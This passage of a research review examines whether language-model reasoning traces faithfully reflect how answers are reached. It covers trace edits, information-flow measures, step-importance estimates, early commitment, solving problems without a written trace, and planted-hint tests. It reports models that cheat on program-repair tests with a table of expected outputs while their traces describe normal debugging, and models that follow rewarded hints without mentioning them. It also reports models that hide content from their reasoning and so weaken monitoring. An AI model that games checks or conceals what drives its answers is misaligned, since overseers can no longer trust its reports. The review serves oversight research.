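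These numbers come mostly from traces the models did not generate themselves. With their own traces, the four R1 models were more consistent on GPQA, at 48% to 59%, but QwQ and OR1 hardly improved. OR1 was also less consistent than R1-32B, the model it was built on, by 11 points on GPQA and 32 on MMLU. Xiong and colleagues attribute the difference to reinforcement learning, but this comparison covers only one pair of models, and OR1 sometimes produced long, repetitive output on MMLU.

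A model can also score high on consistency by copying the last line of the trace. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) gave models correct worked solutions to school mathematics problems with a wrong answer line at the end. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters followed the wrong line in 63% to 100% of cases, compared with 30% for a 14-billion-parameter model and about 1% for one with 32 billion. The direct edit from B to C adds the same kind of line, so when R1-7B follows it, the result shows that the model reads the last line, but reveals very little about whether it uses the reasoning above it. The plausible edit is a better test, and on it the larger models follow the trace more. When answering immediately on GPQA, R1-32B accepted 63% of argued conclusions and 40% of bare ones, while R1-7B accepted 39% and 77%.

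### When the model repairs the edit

If a researcher inserts a wrong multiplication into a trace, the model may write "wait, that's not right", redo the calculation and reach its original answer. A test that compares only final answers, such as Lanham and colleagues' test with planted mistakes, will register no effect from the edit and classify the trace as unimportant. But the answer follows from the full trace, including the correction, and an explanation based on that trace could be entirely faithful.

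Such repairs seem to be common on problems that a model can already solve. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) cut the traces of nine open models at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and applied seven kinds of edit. The mildest edits paraphrased the trace so far or added a correct step by another model. Others inserted random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia, and the adversarial ones added a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact or the start of an unrelated trace. Each model then continued its own edited trace eight times, and the researchers counted it as robust if at least five continuations reached the right answer. Most scores were close to perfect in mathematics, science and logic, and the smallest model was the weakest. The two strongest models still scored above 99% after five wrong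 steps with reasoning between them.

The traces often show how the models recovered. An LLM classifier found expressions of doubt in about 15% of sentences in unedited traces, and in far more just after a hostile or nonsensical edit. The rate returned to normal within about five sentences. Paraphrasing kept the content of the trace but removed most of the hesitation, and doubt stayed at 7% to 8% afterwards. Paraphrasing also caused the most consistent loss of accuracy of all the edits, and early paraphrases shortened the traces by about 60% in most of the models tested.

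The paraphrased trace gives the same reasons as the original, but the model does worse with it, apparently because a confident style leads to less checking. Here the trace influences the answer partly through its tone, which an explanation that only summarises the reasons would leave out.

Von Recum and colleagues kept only problems that every model had solved, so that any error would be due to the edit. This is sensible for measuring robustness, but it limits what the study can show about dependence, because it selects the cases where a model is most able to do without its trace. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) describes a protocol that tests every trace, whether or not the original answer was right. The protocol changes one intermediate value, uses a program to compute the answer that should now follow, and compares the result with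 the result of a placebo edit that preserves the meaning.

A model can also correct an error without showing the correction in its trace. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 into reasoning traces. In one example, the error carries through to a conclusion of $20 at the end of the trace, but the model then correctly answers $18, so an explanation based on the trace would support the wrong answer. Three R1 models reached the correct answer this way on 55% to 78% of edited school mathematics problems and explicitly corrected the error on fewer than 6%. The pattern persisted when the researchers hid the question, so the models weren't simply solving the problem again from the prompt.

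This clearly breaks the link between trace and answer, but the editing may be largely responsible. With unedited traces, models reached a wrong conclusion and then gave the right answer on at most 1.9% of problems. The model with that rate, R1-8B, had wrong traces on 17.5% of problems, so it silently corrected about one wrong trace in nine. Models seem to have much more trouble correcting their own mistakes than planted ones. If so, editing experiments underestimate how much the answer normally depends on the trace.

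Recovery is also much less reliable when nothing obvious contradicts the edit. When Lyu and colleagues began a trace with a false statement about an everyday scene, such as the colour of a wall, the models recovered on only 50% of the questions they could otherwise answer, even though they had the image. They recovered on 69% of questions about charts and 78% of mathematics problems, where a false value tends to conflict with other information. Replacing the image with a written description raised recovery on the everyday scenes to 86%. A planted note that a cover letter is too formal has even less to contradict it than a wrong wall colour, so near-perfect recovery on competition mathematics is weak evidence of what an edit would do to a trace about a letter.

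Researchers disagree on how to score a model that corrects a flaw planted in its reasoning. In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) gave twelve open models a flawed argument for a different answer and let them continue from it. To pass, an output must keep a coherent position from trace to answer, openly justifying any change, and the planted argument must change the position of either the trace or the answer. They found 49.7% of outputs unfaithful, mostly because they were incoherent. A model that spots the flaw, says so and returns to its original answer is coherent, but it fails because the argument changed neither position. Xiong and colleagues' rule would give the same output full marks, so a percentage from either benchmark means little without knowing the scoring rule.

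All of this evidence comes from open models, because experimenters must control the text the model continues from, and commercial services make that difficult. Han and colleagues tried putting the altered reasoning into the conversation for closed models, but the models often treated it as something the user had said.

### Measuring information flow

*Faithfulness as Information Flow*, by Jia, Benton and Easley, approaches the link without planting errors. The question is whether the information that settles the answer travels from the prompt through the trace, or takes a shortcut from the prompt straight to the answer. With P for the prompt, R for the trace and A for the answer, the three properties of a faithful trace become:

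- Sufficiency: H(A | R) is low.
- Completeness: I(P; A | R) ≈ 0.
- Necessity: A depends causally on R, so that changing R changes A.

H(A | R) is the entropy of the answer given the trace, or the uncertainty about the answer that remains after reading the trace. It is 2 bits if the trace leaves four options equally likely and 0 if the trace determines the answer. I(P; A | R) is the further reduction in uncertainty from also reading the prompt, or H(A | R) − H(A | P, R). Suppose a trace leaves B and C equally likely, so 1 bit of uncertainty remains, and a hint in the prompt makes the model choose C every time. Then the prompt supplies 1 bit that the trace lacks, and the trace is incomplete. Necessity can't be calculated from the texts alone, because it concerns what would happen if the trace were different.

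The researchers estimate sufficiency by having a separate model read the trace and measuring that model's uncertainty about the answer. They use masking and gradients for the other properties.

Masking relies on the fact that a language model computes each new token by drawing on the earlier ones, through a mechanism called attention. The researchers can block some of those connections. If they cut the answer off from the prompt, they get the answer probabilities that the trace supports by itself, p(A | R). If they cut it off from the trace, they get p(A | P). They compare each with the normal probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, which is zero when two distributions are identical:

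- Direct effect of the prompt: D(p(A | P, R) ‖ p(A | R)), which should be low.
- Necessity of the trace: D(p(A | P, R) ‖ p(A | P)), which should be high.

The gradient measures estimate how much the probability of the answer would shift if the numbers that represent each token changed slightly. Adding up this sensitivity over the prompt and over the trace gives each one's share of the total. The model appears to be using the trace when the trace has a large share, and taking a shortcut past it when the prompt does.

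Neither technique shows whether the information that influences the answer is stated in the trace. A mask stops the answer from attending directly to the prompt, but the model processes every token of the trace with access to the prompt, so a hint could in principle reach the answer through the model's internal states without being stated in the trace. The gradient shares are sums over tokens, so a very long trace may get a large share partly because of its length.

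The researchers checked the measures on GPQA questions with planted hints, where four LLM judges decided whether the trace acknowledged the hint's influence. Qwen3-8B's traces did so in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B's in 54.3%. The entropy and gradient measures, which did not use these judgments, ranked the two models in the same order. The masking measure of necessity ranked them in the opposite order, with a statistically significant difference, because removing the trace shifted Qwen3-8B's answers less than DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B's.

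The paper doesn't identify the cause of this bias, but it may arise because the hint is also in the prompt. If a model writes that the professor suggested B and then answers B, it could have reached the same answer from the prompt alone. Removing the trace would then change little, even though the trace accurately reported the hint. Parcalabescu and Frank raised much the same objection to edited traces on easy questions. The measures that passed also faced only a weak test, since random scores would put two models in the right order half the time.

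### Training the answer to go through the trace

Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't reliably strengthen the link between the trace and the final answer. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, trained two small models on tasks with checkable answers and tracked how well a monitor could use their traces to detect the influence of hints. Detection often improved early in training, depending on the data. The improvement came with narrower outputs and more attention to the prompt, while attention from the answer to the trace tended to fall. However, attention is only weak evidence about whether the answer depends on the trace, and for one model the hint-detection scores rose and fell with scores on the B-to-C kind of test.

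Some researchers respond by changing the reward, for example by rewarding traces that help a predictor. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* leaves the reward alone and changes how the model learns from it. The researchers tried four changes to the update, the step that adjusts the model's weights after a round of scored attempts:

- The update mask blocks the answer's view of the prompt while the update is being computed.
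- The gradient mask leaves that view open but stops the model from learning through it.
- The CoT gradient lets only the positions in the trace contribute to the change in weights.
- FACT disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt and trains the model to cope, so that it leans less on the prompt.

In the first trial, arithmetic problems came with a guess attributed to a Stanford professor, and the guess was right 75% of the time. A one-billion-parameter model trained in the usual way increasingly followed wrong guesses and seldom mentioned them. All four changes made the hinted value appear in the trace much more often. This count overstates how often the model mentioned the hint, because when the guess is right, any trace that works out the correct answer contains the same number. In a more convincing check, the researchers altered the hint in either the prompt or the trace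 and compared the effects on the answer. Under ordinary training, the copy in the prompt came to matter more, but with the two masks and the CoT gradient, the copy in the trace mattered about as much or more.

Another trial asked models to repair faulty programs and rewarded them for passing tests that they could see. All the models learned to cheat by using a table of the expected outputs, and they passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. Under ordinary training, the trace almost never mentioned the table and instead described a normal search for bugs. The gradient mask didn't help. With the other three changes, the table appeared in the trace far more often, but none of the four methods stopped the cheating.

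The CoT gradient also had some effect beyond the situations it was trained on. The researchers used it to train a seven-billion-parameter model on ordinary mathematics without hints, then added wrong hints. The model followed them about as often as a normally trained model did. When it followed a hint, the hinted value appeared in about 90% of its traces, whereas the normally trained model's traces revealed hints less and less as training went on. This disclosure may be the more useful property for explanations, because readers can discount a bad influence only if the trace shows it. The largest model in these trials had 12 billion parameters, and the masks were already too computationally demanding for the mathematics runs.

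### Without a single answer to extract

Xiong and colleagues' tests depend most heavily on multiple choice. The shifted list needs lettered options, the scoring rule depends on which letter should follow, and both trace-to-answer measures compare letters. Draft reliance has no obvious counterpart for advice on a cover letter. With multiple choice, the immediate answer is distinct from the explained answer, but with advice the whole reply is the answer, and the model may do some of its thinking while writing it. The robustness study needs answers that a program can mark as right or wrong.

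The information-flow measures are less restricted, because they work on the probability of whatever text the model wrote, and the researchers did apply them to whole programs. *LIFT* (2025) uses a similar quantity for edited traces. It takes the log-probability of the original answer a given the question q and the trace r, and subtracts the log-probability after a change to step i:

log p(a | q, r) − log p(a | q, r⁽ⁱ⁾)

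Measuring how an edit to the reasoning trace changes the probability of the original reply doesn't require a multiple-choice answer. But for a reply of three paragraphs, it scores only one exact wording. An edit that makes the model write "delete the first paragraph" instead of "cut the opening" would lower the probability of the original text without changing the advice. Most of the tokens in a reply also follow from grammar and the tokens just before them.

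An LLM judge can identify the position a text takes regardless of its wording. Han and colleagues used one for legal questions and paper reviews as well as mathematics, and it agreed closely with human annotators (an F1 score of 0.95, where 1 is perfect). They still needed a fixed list of positions for each task.

An experimenter could test all three properties on the cover letter by resampling the reply many times and counting how often it advises cutting the opening. To test necessity, they would change the note that the opening is generic to say that it is strong, then compare how often the advice appears with how often it appears after no edit and after a harmless edit. To test completeness, they would keep the trace fixed, delete the friend's remark from the prompt and resample. If the advice became rarer, the remark had influenced the reply without going through the trace. To test sufficiency,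 they could have another model read only the trace and estimate how likely the advice is.

Comparing how often a piece of advice occurs in open-ended replies takes many more samples than comparing multiple-choice letters. If the advice occurs in about half of the replies, 30 replies per version give a standard error of 13 percentage points on the difference between two versions. Detecting a change of 10 points takes at least 200 replies per version, and the judge has to read all of them.

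## Which steps of a long trace affect the answer, and whether readers can tell

A final answer can depend on a reasoning trace as a whole but depend very little on most of its sentences. An explanation based on several hundred steps has to omit nearly all of them, so its writer needs a way to tell which ones mattered. The natural way is to read the trace and pick out the steps that look decisive. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*. They measured how much each step changed the likely answer, then asked language models to find the important steps from the text alone.

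### Measuring what one step adds

To measure a step, the researchers stop the trace just before it, let the model continue from there many times, and count how often it reaches the same final answer as the original trace. They then do the same from just after the step. The difference is what the step added. In the notation of reinforcement learning, where s is the text so far (the prompt and all earlier steps) and a is the next step:

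- Value: V(s) is the probability that a continuation from s earns a reward.
- Value after the step: Q(s, a) is the same probability once the model has written a.
- Advantage: A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the advantage measures whether a step helped the model to be right. The reward can instead be 1 for whatever answer the original trace reached, right or wrong, which gives the self-advantage. This is the relevant quantity for explanations, because a reader wants to know why the model gave its answer.

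In one of the paper's examples, the model wrote more than 300 steps on a competition geometry problem. At step 220 it wrote that it might have made an error in setting up the problem and would check. At step 305 it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. Both steps read like routine self-checks, but step 220 made no difference to the probability of the final answer, while step 305 uncovered a wrong sign in the point's position and the probability rose from about 52% to about 94%, a self-advantage of 0.42. A good short explanation of this answer would mention the corrected sign and could omit step 220, but a reader could not tell that from the opening words of the two steps.

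The estimates use 50 runs from each point in the trace, which is too few to judge steps individually. Comparing 50 runs on each side of a step reliably detects only changes of about 0.28 or more, and detecting a change of 0.1 would take nearly 400 on each side. Du and colleagues therefore assume that the value stays level for a stretch of steps and then jumps. An algorithm divides the trace into these level stretches and pools the runs within each, so a stretch of 25 steps has 1,250 runs. A step counts as consequential if there is at least a 95% probability that the value rises or falls by more than 0.1 there, and if the jump can be pinpointed to that step alone.

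The rule's selections seem stable. When the researchers split the runs in half and selected steps using one half, 97% to 99% of the selected steps also passed in the other half, compared with 10% to 36% under a conventional test of each step alone. The rule's main weakness is in handling gradual change. In simulations where the value climbed steadily over five steps, it usually selected one of them as the consequential step, although no single step was responsible. The researchers estimate that such climbs occur in a small minority of traces, at most about 13% for the longest ones.

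### Few steps change the outcome

The main data come from three small Qwen3 models (1.7 to 8 billion parameters), which answered 180 mathematics problems ten times each. The problems range from school exercises to competition questions. Turning on the models' optional thinking mode lengthens their output from a worked solution of dozens of steps to a trace of hundreds. Because of the cost, the researchers ran only the smallest model with thinking mode on, and only on three of the six problem sets.

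For the smallest model, about 1.8% of steps were consequential with thinking mode off and about 0.5% with it on, or one or two steps in a 300-step trace with thinking on. These percentages are low partly because the strict rule discards jumps that are probably real but hard to place. But across all the models, the algorithm detected 17,310 jumps and kept 7,563, so including the discarded ones would only slightly more than double the total.

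In correct solutions, expressions of doubt and self-checks most often affected the answer, along with calculations when thinking mode was on. This fits von Recum and colleagues' finding that models do worse when a paraphrase removes the hesitation from their traces. In wrong solutions, the step that states the final answer most often affected it. With thinking mode off, the model often seems to have produced its wrong answer at the end instead of working toward it. An explanation based on the preceding work would then describe reasoning that did not lead to that answer.

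Nearly every response to the hardest problems had at least one consequential step, but correct answers to school problems very often had none. When a response has no consequential step, the accurate explanation is that the model would nearly always give that answer to that question. No selection of steps explains why it gave that answer rather than another.

The measure shows where the outcome became more likely, not which steps the answer depends on. Du and colleagues give the example of a logical expression that a strong model evaluates correctly on every run. A step that evaluates part of the expression is logically necessary, but its advantage is zero because the model would have written that step, or an equivalent one, anyway. An explanation of the answer could still reasonably include it.

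The same thing can happen with advice on a cover letter. Suppose that at some point in the trace the model notes in 90% of runs that the opening is generic, and that it always advises cutting the opening after this note but only half the time without it. Before the note, the probability of the advice is already 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, so the note's advantage is 0.05, too small to count. But compared with the runs in which the model wrote something else at that point, the difference is 0.5. Du and colleagues prove the general relation. If π(a | s) is the probability that the model writes step a at this point, then

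A_LOO(s, a) = A(s, a) / (1 − π(a | s))

where A_LOO, the leave-one-out advantage, compares the step only with its alternatives. Here it is 0.05 / 0.1 = 0.5. For many explanations this is probably the better quantity, since "because the opening is generic" suggests that the advice would have been different otherwise. The researchers did not measure it, because someone would first have to decide when two differently worded steps are really different steps.

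### When the outcome is likely from the first step

Du and colleagues also tracked the probability of the correct answer through each response. With thinking mode off, this probability stayed above 50% from the first step onward in 24% of the smallest model's responses. With thinking mode on, the share was 61%. Across model sizes, the share rose from 25% for the smallest model to 39% for the largest. These responses accounted for most of the accuracy gained from size and from thinking mode, while responses that started badly and recovered accounted for little of it.

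The 61% is somewhat inflated because the researchers left out the 19% of thinking-mode responses that had more than 600 steps. If the correct answer was not likely throughout any of those responses, the share would be 49%, still about twice the figure without thinking mode.

A high value at the first step shows that the model nearly always reaches the right answer by some route, but not that it could answer without writing a trace, because every run from that step still writes a full one first. Similarly, someone who adds up a long column of numbers correctly 99 times in 100 has a high value at the first number but still needs to do the sum. Du and colleagues take these figures to mean that more of the problems are effectively solved before the response begins, which is a stronger claim than the measurement supports.

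Wrong answers developed differently. The wrong answer was likely throughout in only 1% to 3% of wrong responses with thinking mode off and 12.4% with it on. With thinking mode on, 59% of wrong responses reached their answer gradually, with no single step accounting for as much as half of the rise in its probability. These responses are hard to explain briefly, because a short explanation has to pick out particular steps.

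The paper's closest test to an ordinary question used 100 posts in which people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The model had to answer A or B. Without a hint, 58% of its responses contained a consequential step. When the prompt added that an expert thought the post's author was not in the wrong, the share fell to 15%. This low share is almost a mathematical consequence of the model agreeing with the expert 95% of the time, which left little room for any step to make the answer more likely. In the example that Du and colleagues print, the model discusses the joke at issue for several paragraphs, cites the expert near the end and concludes that the post's author was not in the wrong. A reader would naturally take the sentence about the expert as the turning point. The expert's opinion did cause the answer, but the probability of that answer had been close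 to 1 throughout the trace.

### Judges, critics and expert readers

Du and colleagues tested whether LLMs can tell from the text which steps affect the answer. They gave four LLM judges the question, the correct answer, the whole response and one step, and asked how much that step had changed the probability of the final answer. They also trained critics by fitting the same four models to the measured values on most of the problems, and tested them on the rest.

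Even a perfect reader could not get a perfect score, because the labels come from a limited number of runs. The researchers computed a noise ceiling by using the estimates from half of the runs to predict the labels from the other half. Measured by precision averaged over all possible cut-offs, the best judge scored 0.065, compared with about 0.02 for chance and about 0.6 for the ceiling. The smaller judges did worse, and the smallest was at chance.

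Training helped the critics, mostly with wrong answers. The table shows the results when each critic flags only its top-ranked 0.5% of steps, on the kinds of problems it was trained on.

| Share of flagged steps that were consequential | Correct final answer | Wrong final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | about 2% | about 2–3% |
| Trained critics | 8–16% | 55–60% |
| Noise ceiling | 72% | 61–62% |

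When the answer is wrong, the precision of the critics' most confident choices is close to the ceiling set by noise, but it falls to about half the ceiling when they flag 2% of steps. Some of this success may come from simply flagging the line that states the wrong answer. When the answer is correct, roughly nine out of ten flagged steps made no measurable difference. The largest critics did hardly better than the smallest, which suggests that the text limits performance more than the critics' ability does. Results were similar for solutions by the 8-billion-parameter model, but the critics were further below the ceiling on thinking-mode traces. However, no judge was larger than 32 billion parameters, and the judges' scores were still rising with size, so a current frontier model might well do better.

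This matters for explanations that summarise a trace, such as those in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. A model asked for the key events has to choose them by reading the trace, as Du and colleagues' judges did, and may emphasise steps that had no effect on the answer.

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked in *FAITHCOT-BENCH* whether a single trace can be judged faithful or not, without identifying its important steps. Two experts in language model reasoning labelled more than 1,000 traces that four models had written on questions about logic, general knowledge, mathematics and biology. They judged about a third of the traces unfaithful, including 23% of those that led to correct answers. They judged nearly half of the traces that led to wrong answers faithful.

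The experts agreed closely (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was between 0.81 and 0.97), but only after they had discussed their differences and discarded the cases they couldn't resolve. More importantly, they could judge only by the text. Their guidelines listed visible signs, such as skipped steps and one-sided use of the evidence, on the theory that unfaithful reasoning tends to show them. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human ratings of faithfulness applies here, because the experts would have passed a trace with no skipped steps even if it had played no part in the answer.

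The benchmark's comparison of 11 automatic detectors should be read with the same caution. LLM judges matched the experts best overall. The better of the two judging methods had F1 scores (which combine missed cases and false alarms, with 100 as perfect) of 68 to 79 on traces by Llama 3.1 8B. Detectors that edit the trace did less well on most sets, and best on mathematics. But LLM judges use the same text and much the same signs as the experts did, so their higher scores may show only that they judge traces in a similar way.

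Shen and colleagues also conclude that unfaithfulness is harder to detect in stronger models, because the judge's F1 scores dropped to between 42 and 55 on traces by Gemini 2.5 Flash. They suggest that stronger models write more deceptively plausible traces. But much of the drop may simply be due to F1 falling when there are fewer cases to find. The score for random guessing also fell, from an average of 40 on the Llama traces to 23 on the Gemini ones, and the judge beat chance by a similar or larger ratio on Gemini's traces.

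### Answers settled before the trace is finished

Researchers look at a model's internal states to tell whether it already had its answer while it was still writing, which resampling can't show. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the logit lens, which converts the internal state at a given point directly into probabilities for the next word. They counted the model as committed to the correct answer if that answer had a probability above 0.3 at the end of a step, then checked whether the trace had stated it yet. Across nine open models and seven closed benchmarks, the two measures matched on 61.9% of steps.

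The match depended far more on the benchmark than on the model. It was 91% for one model on a set of explicit logic puzzles and 4% for another on a planning task. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs answered 98% of the questions in that planning task correctly. In one example that Li and colleagues show in detail, this model had committed to its answer by the first step of its trace.

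The most common mismatch, accounting for 58% of all cases, was a step in which the signal hardly changed while the written reasoning continued. Li and colleagues describe these steps as written after the model has settled on an answer. Two interventions support this description. Replacing the text of these steps left accuracy unchanged, and cutting the trace off at one of them gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it off at a random step. Much of the text in these steps therefore probably doesn't contribute to the answer.

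It is less clear that the answer had always been settled. The definition requires only that the signal be flat while it disagrees with the text, so a signal stuck near zero would also qualify. In 85% of these cases, the researchers' separate detector for early commitment did not fire. The threshold is also lenient, since a model could pass it while giving two options a probability of 0.5 each, but the agreement figures changed little with other thresholds between 0.1 and 0.5. Finally, the lens tracks the correct answer, which isn't always the one the model eventually gives.

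Li and colleagues also had three LLM judges classify mismatches from the text alone. The judges agreed with one another, but they labelled 82% of the cases as early commitment instead of idle continuation. The researchers conclude that reading the text misses much of the behaviour. But the two categories are close, and a judge that chooses early commitment has still identified that the answer came early, so this is weaker evidence against readers' ability to judge a trace than Du and colleagues' results.

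Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked even earlier, at the last token before the trace begins. They tested five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible. For each task they averaged the internal states that preceded "yes" and "no" answers separately, then used the difference to predict the answer to new questions. The table gives the range across the five models. The first column is the AUC, the chance that a random "yes" case scores higher than a random "no" case (0.5 is no better than guessing). The second is the change in accuracy from writing a trace, in percentage points.

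| Task | Answer predictable before the trace (AUC) | Change in accuracy from a trace |
|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | −10 to +12 |
| Social acceptability | 0.99–1.00 | −1 to +3 |
| Sports | 0.81–0.96 | +7 to +11 |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 0 to +24 |

The model's state before the trace best predicts the answer on tasks where the trace is least useful. It predicts the answer much less well on logical deduction, where most of the models benefit from working through the premises. Li and colleagues describe a similar pattern in earlier work by Boppana and colleagues, in which early commitment to an answer was especially common on easier tasks, and models really did change their answer partway through some harder ones.

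High predictability doesn't prove that the model has decided, because a question about a social blunder may contain enough information to forecast the verdict, whatever the model does with it. Cox and colleagues therefore pushed the model's internal states in the direction of the opposite answer while it wrote its trace. This flipped answers more often than equally large pushes in unrelated directions, so the direction does affect the answer. However, they pushed at every token of the trace, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the state before the trace. In a reasoning model, both kinds of push rarely flipped the answer.

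The most troubling result for explanations is the faulty reasoning the models wrote when pushed. In one case, the model switched to calling a sentence about Lionel Messi plausible, and its trace supported the new verdict by stating that Messi is a basketball player. An explanation based on that trace would give the false premise as the reason, when the real cause was the push. In other cases, the trace gave true premises and then drew a conclusion that didn't follow.

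Cahlik and colleagues' scheme hides the answer while the model writes the explanation, but this doesn't prevent post-hoc reasoning if the model has in effect settled on an answer before the trace begins. The trace may then already be a justification of that answer, which would make an explanation based on it indirectly post-hoc.

A trace can still change an answer that forms early. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task that Cox and colleagues tested, replacing the whole trace with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers. But on the anachronisms task, where the models hardly needed a trace, replacing it with an argument for the opposite answer changed more than half of every model's answers. Experiments that insert misleading steps therefore show that a trace can change the answer, but not that the model's own trace did.

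### Solving problems without a written trace

All these measurements come from fairly small models, and what a model can do without a trace changes quickly. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models on 43 benchmarks without written reasoning and rated each question's difficulty by how long people need to answer it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered half of the questions that take people about three minutes, and this time horizon had doubled roughly every year since 2019. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* applies the same test to a later OpenAI model and estimates a horizon of about 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because few of the test's questions were too hard for the model.

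The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, found a similar jump. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that help overseers follow a model's work are weakening. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), the study found that GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The limit for the models tested before it was about 6 minutes.

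Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text, appears to be part of the cause. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by a team at OpenAI, found that models that predict text better also reason better without writing a trace, and that some architectural changes have the same effect. The team calls its measures imperfect proxies, but expects traces to become less informative as models become more capable.

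These tests forbid the trace, so they measure what a model can do without one, not how much it leaves out when it is free to write. Their results still limit what a reader can infer from a trace. When a model couldn't solve a problem without a trace, the trace had to contain at least some of the work, and an explanation based on the trace could draw on that work. This argument now covers fewer problems, because models can solve more of them without a trace. A person might spend ten minutes on a cover letter before deciding to cut the opening. If the comparison with mathematics problems holds at all, a current model could decide this before writing a word, and its trace might then contain the real reason, a different one, or none.

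Omissions from a trace are also becoming less informative. AISI told models to omit particular content from their reasoning, and 凤凰网 reports that recent models did this better than earlier ones, though not consistently over traces of tens of thousands of words. The OpenAI team found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both strengthen this kind of control. AISI tested only models that were explicitly told to omit something, so its results don't show how often this happens in normal use. Still, the absence of the friend's remark from a trace about the letter is now weaker evidence that the remark had no influence.

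### What a free-text version would need

Nearly all of these results come from mathematics or from benchmarks with a fixed set of answers. Even for the messy posts about personal conflicts, the model had to answer A or B. Du and colleagues' reward depends on having fixed answers, because a program checks whether each run reached the same final answer as the original.

For the cover letter, the reward could be 1 if an LLM judge finds that the reply advises cutting the opening, and 0 if it doesn't. At 50 replies per step, a trace of 300 steps needs 15,000 replies. The judge could check the same replies for several pieces of advice, and would need to because each may depend on different steps. For example, the step that made the model comment on the letter's length may not be the one that made it criticise the opening. The model may also make some decisions while writing the reply, after the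 trace has ended, so the measurement would have to continue through the reply's sentences.

The judge's mistakes would hide some of the steps. If it misses the advice in a fraction m of the replies that contain it, and sees it in a fraction f of those that don't, then a true jump of Δ appears as

Δ × (1 − m − f)

With both error rates at 10%, a real jump of 0.12 would appear as 0.096, which is below the threshold. If the errors also depend on wording, a step that changes only how the model phrases its advice could appear to change the advice itself.

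Tests of early commitment would need more adaptation. The logit lens tracks a particular answer word, and advice has none. Cox and colleagues' method could be used because it needs only two groups of cases, which here would be letters whose replies advise cutting the opening and letters whose replies don't. They used 500 training examples for each task. A study of cover letters would need a similar number of different letters, with enough in each group, and would have to check that the prediction reflects the model's decision and not just how weak the opening is.

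## Planted hints in multiple-choice questions: scoring and training

Du and colleagues' judges had to find the important steps of a trace without knowing what to look for. The hint test avoids this problem because the scorer checks for one known influence. Most published claims that traces are unfaithful rely on this test.

### How the test works

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes a typical version, with 498 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and GPQA:

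1. The model answers a question without a hint and chooses, say, A.
2. It answers the same question with a hint that points to a wrong option, for example that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. If the answer switches from A to C, the experimenter counts the case as influenced. All other cases drop out, including switches from A to B.
4. A scorer reads the trace of each influenced case and decides whether it acknowledges the hint. The score is the share of influenced cases in which it does.

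The best-known results come from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In April 2025, the company reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. When the hint came with a statement that the model had gained unauthorised access to a system, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a preference for short answers doesn't explain the omissions.

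Anthropic also trained a Claude model further on hard mathematics and coding problems, expecting it to disclose more in its trace as it came to rely on the trace more. Disclosure rose at first but levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA. In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded wrong answers that agreed with a hint. The model learned to give them in more than 99% of cases, but in most test environments its traces mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time.

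Later results on other models are higher and vary widely. Young tested 12 open-weight models from nine developers, using Claude Sonnet 4 as the main scorer. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and the overall rate was 69.7%. Model size explained almost none of the variation. QwQ and OLMo 3.1, which both have 32 billion parameters, scored 56% and 81%.

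DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study, nearly double Anthropic's figure. Young suggests that the difference may be due to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement used by the judge, and changes to the hosted model since 2025. The wording of the hints probably matters a lot. Anthropic's unauthorised-access hint left it to the model whether to use the information, while Young's told the model to use it, and it is more natural to mention an instruction in a trace than an aside.

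Young ran each question only once with each hint, so some answers may also have switched for other reasons, and a truthful trace would not cite the hint in those cases. A hint about the model's own earlier answer had the lowest acknowledgement rate, 35.5%, but it also changed few answers, 650 out of 5,976. If a neutral sentence would have made the models switch on 6% of questions, and a third of those switches had landed on the hinted option by chance, that would account for about 120 of the 650 cases. This could explain part of the low rate, but not most of it.

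Young also searched the traces and the final replies separately for keywords related to the hint. On average, the keywords appeared in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of replies. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) similarly reports that the hint appeared only in the trace in 55.4% of 10,506 influenced cases. A reply may just state an option, so leaving out the hint doesn't make it false. But a user who sees only the reply would miss an influence that an explanation drawn from the trace could have reported.

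### Asking the model afterwards

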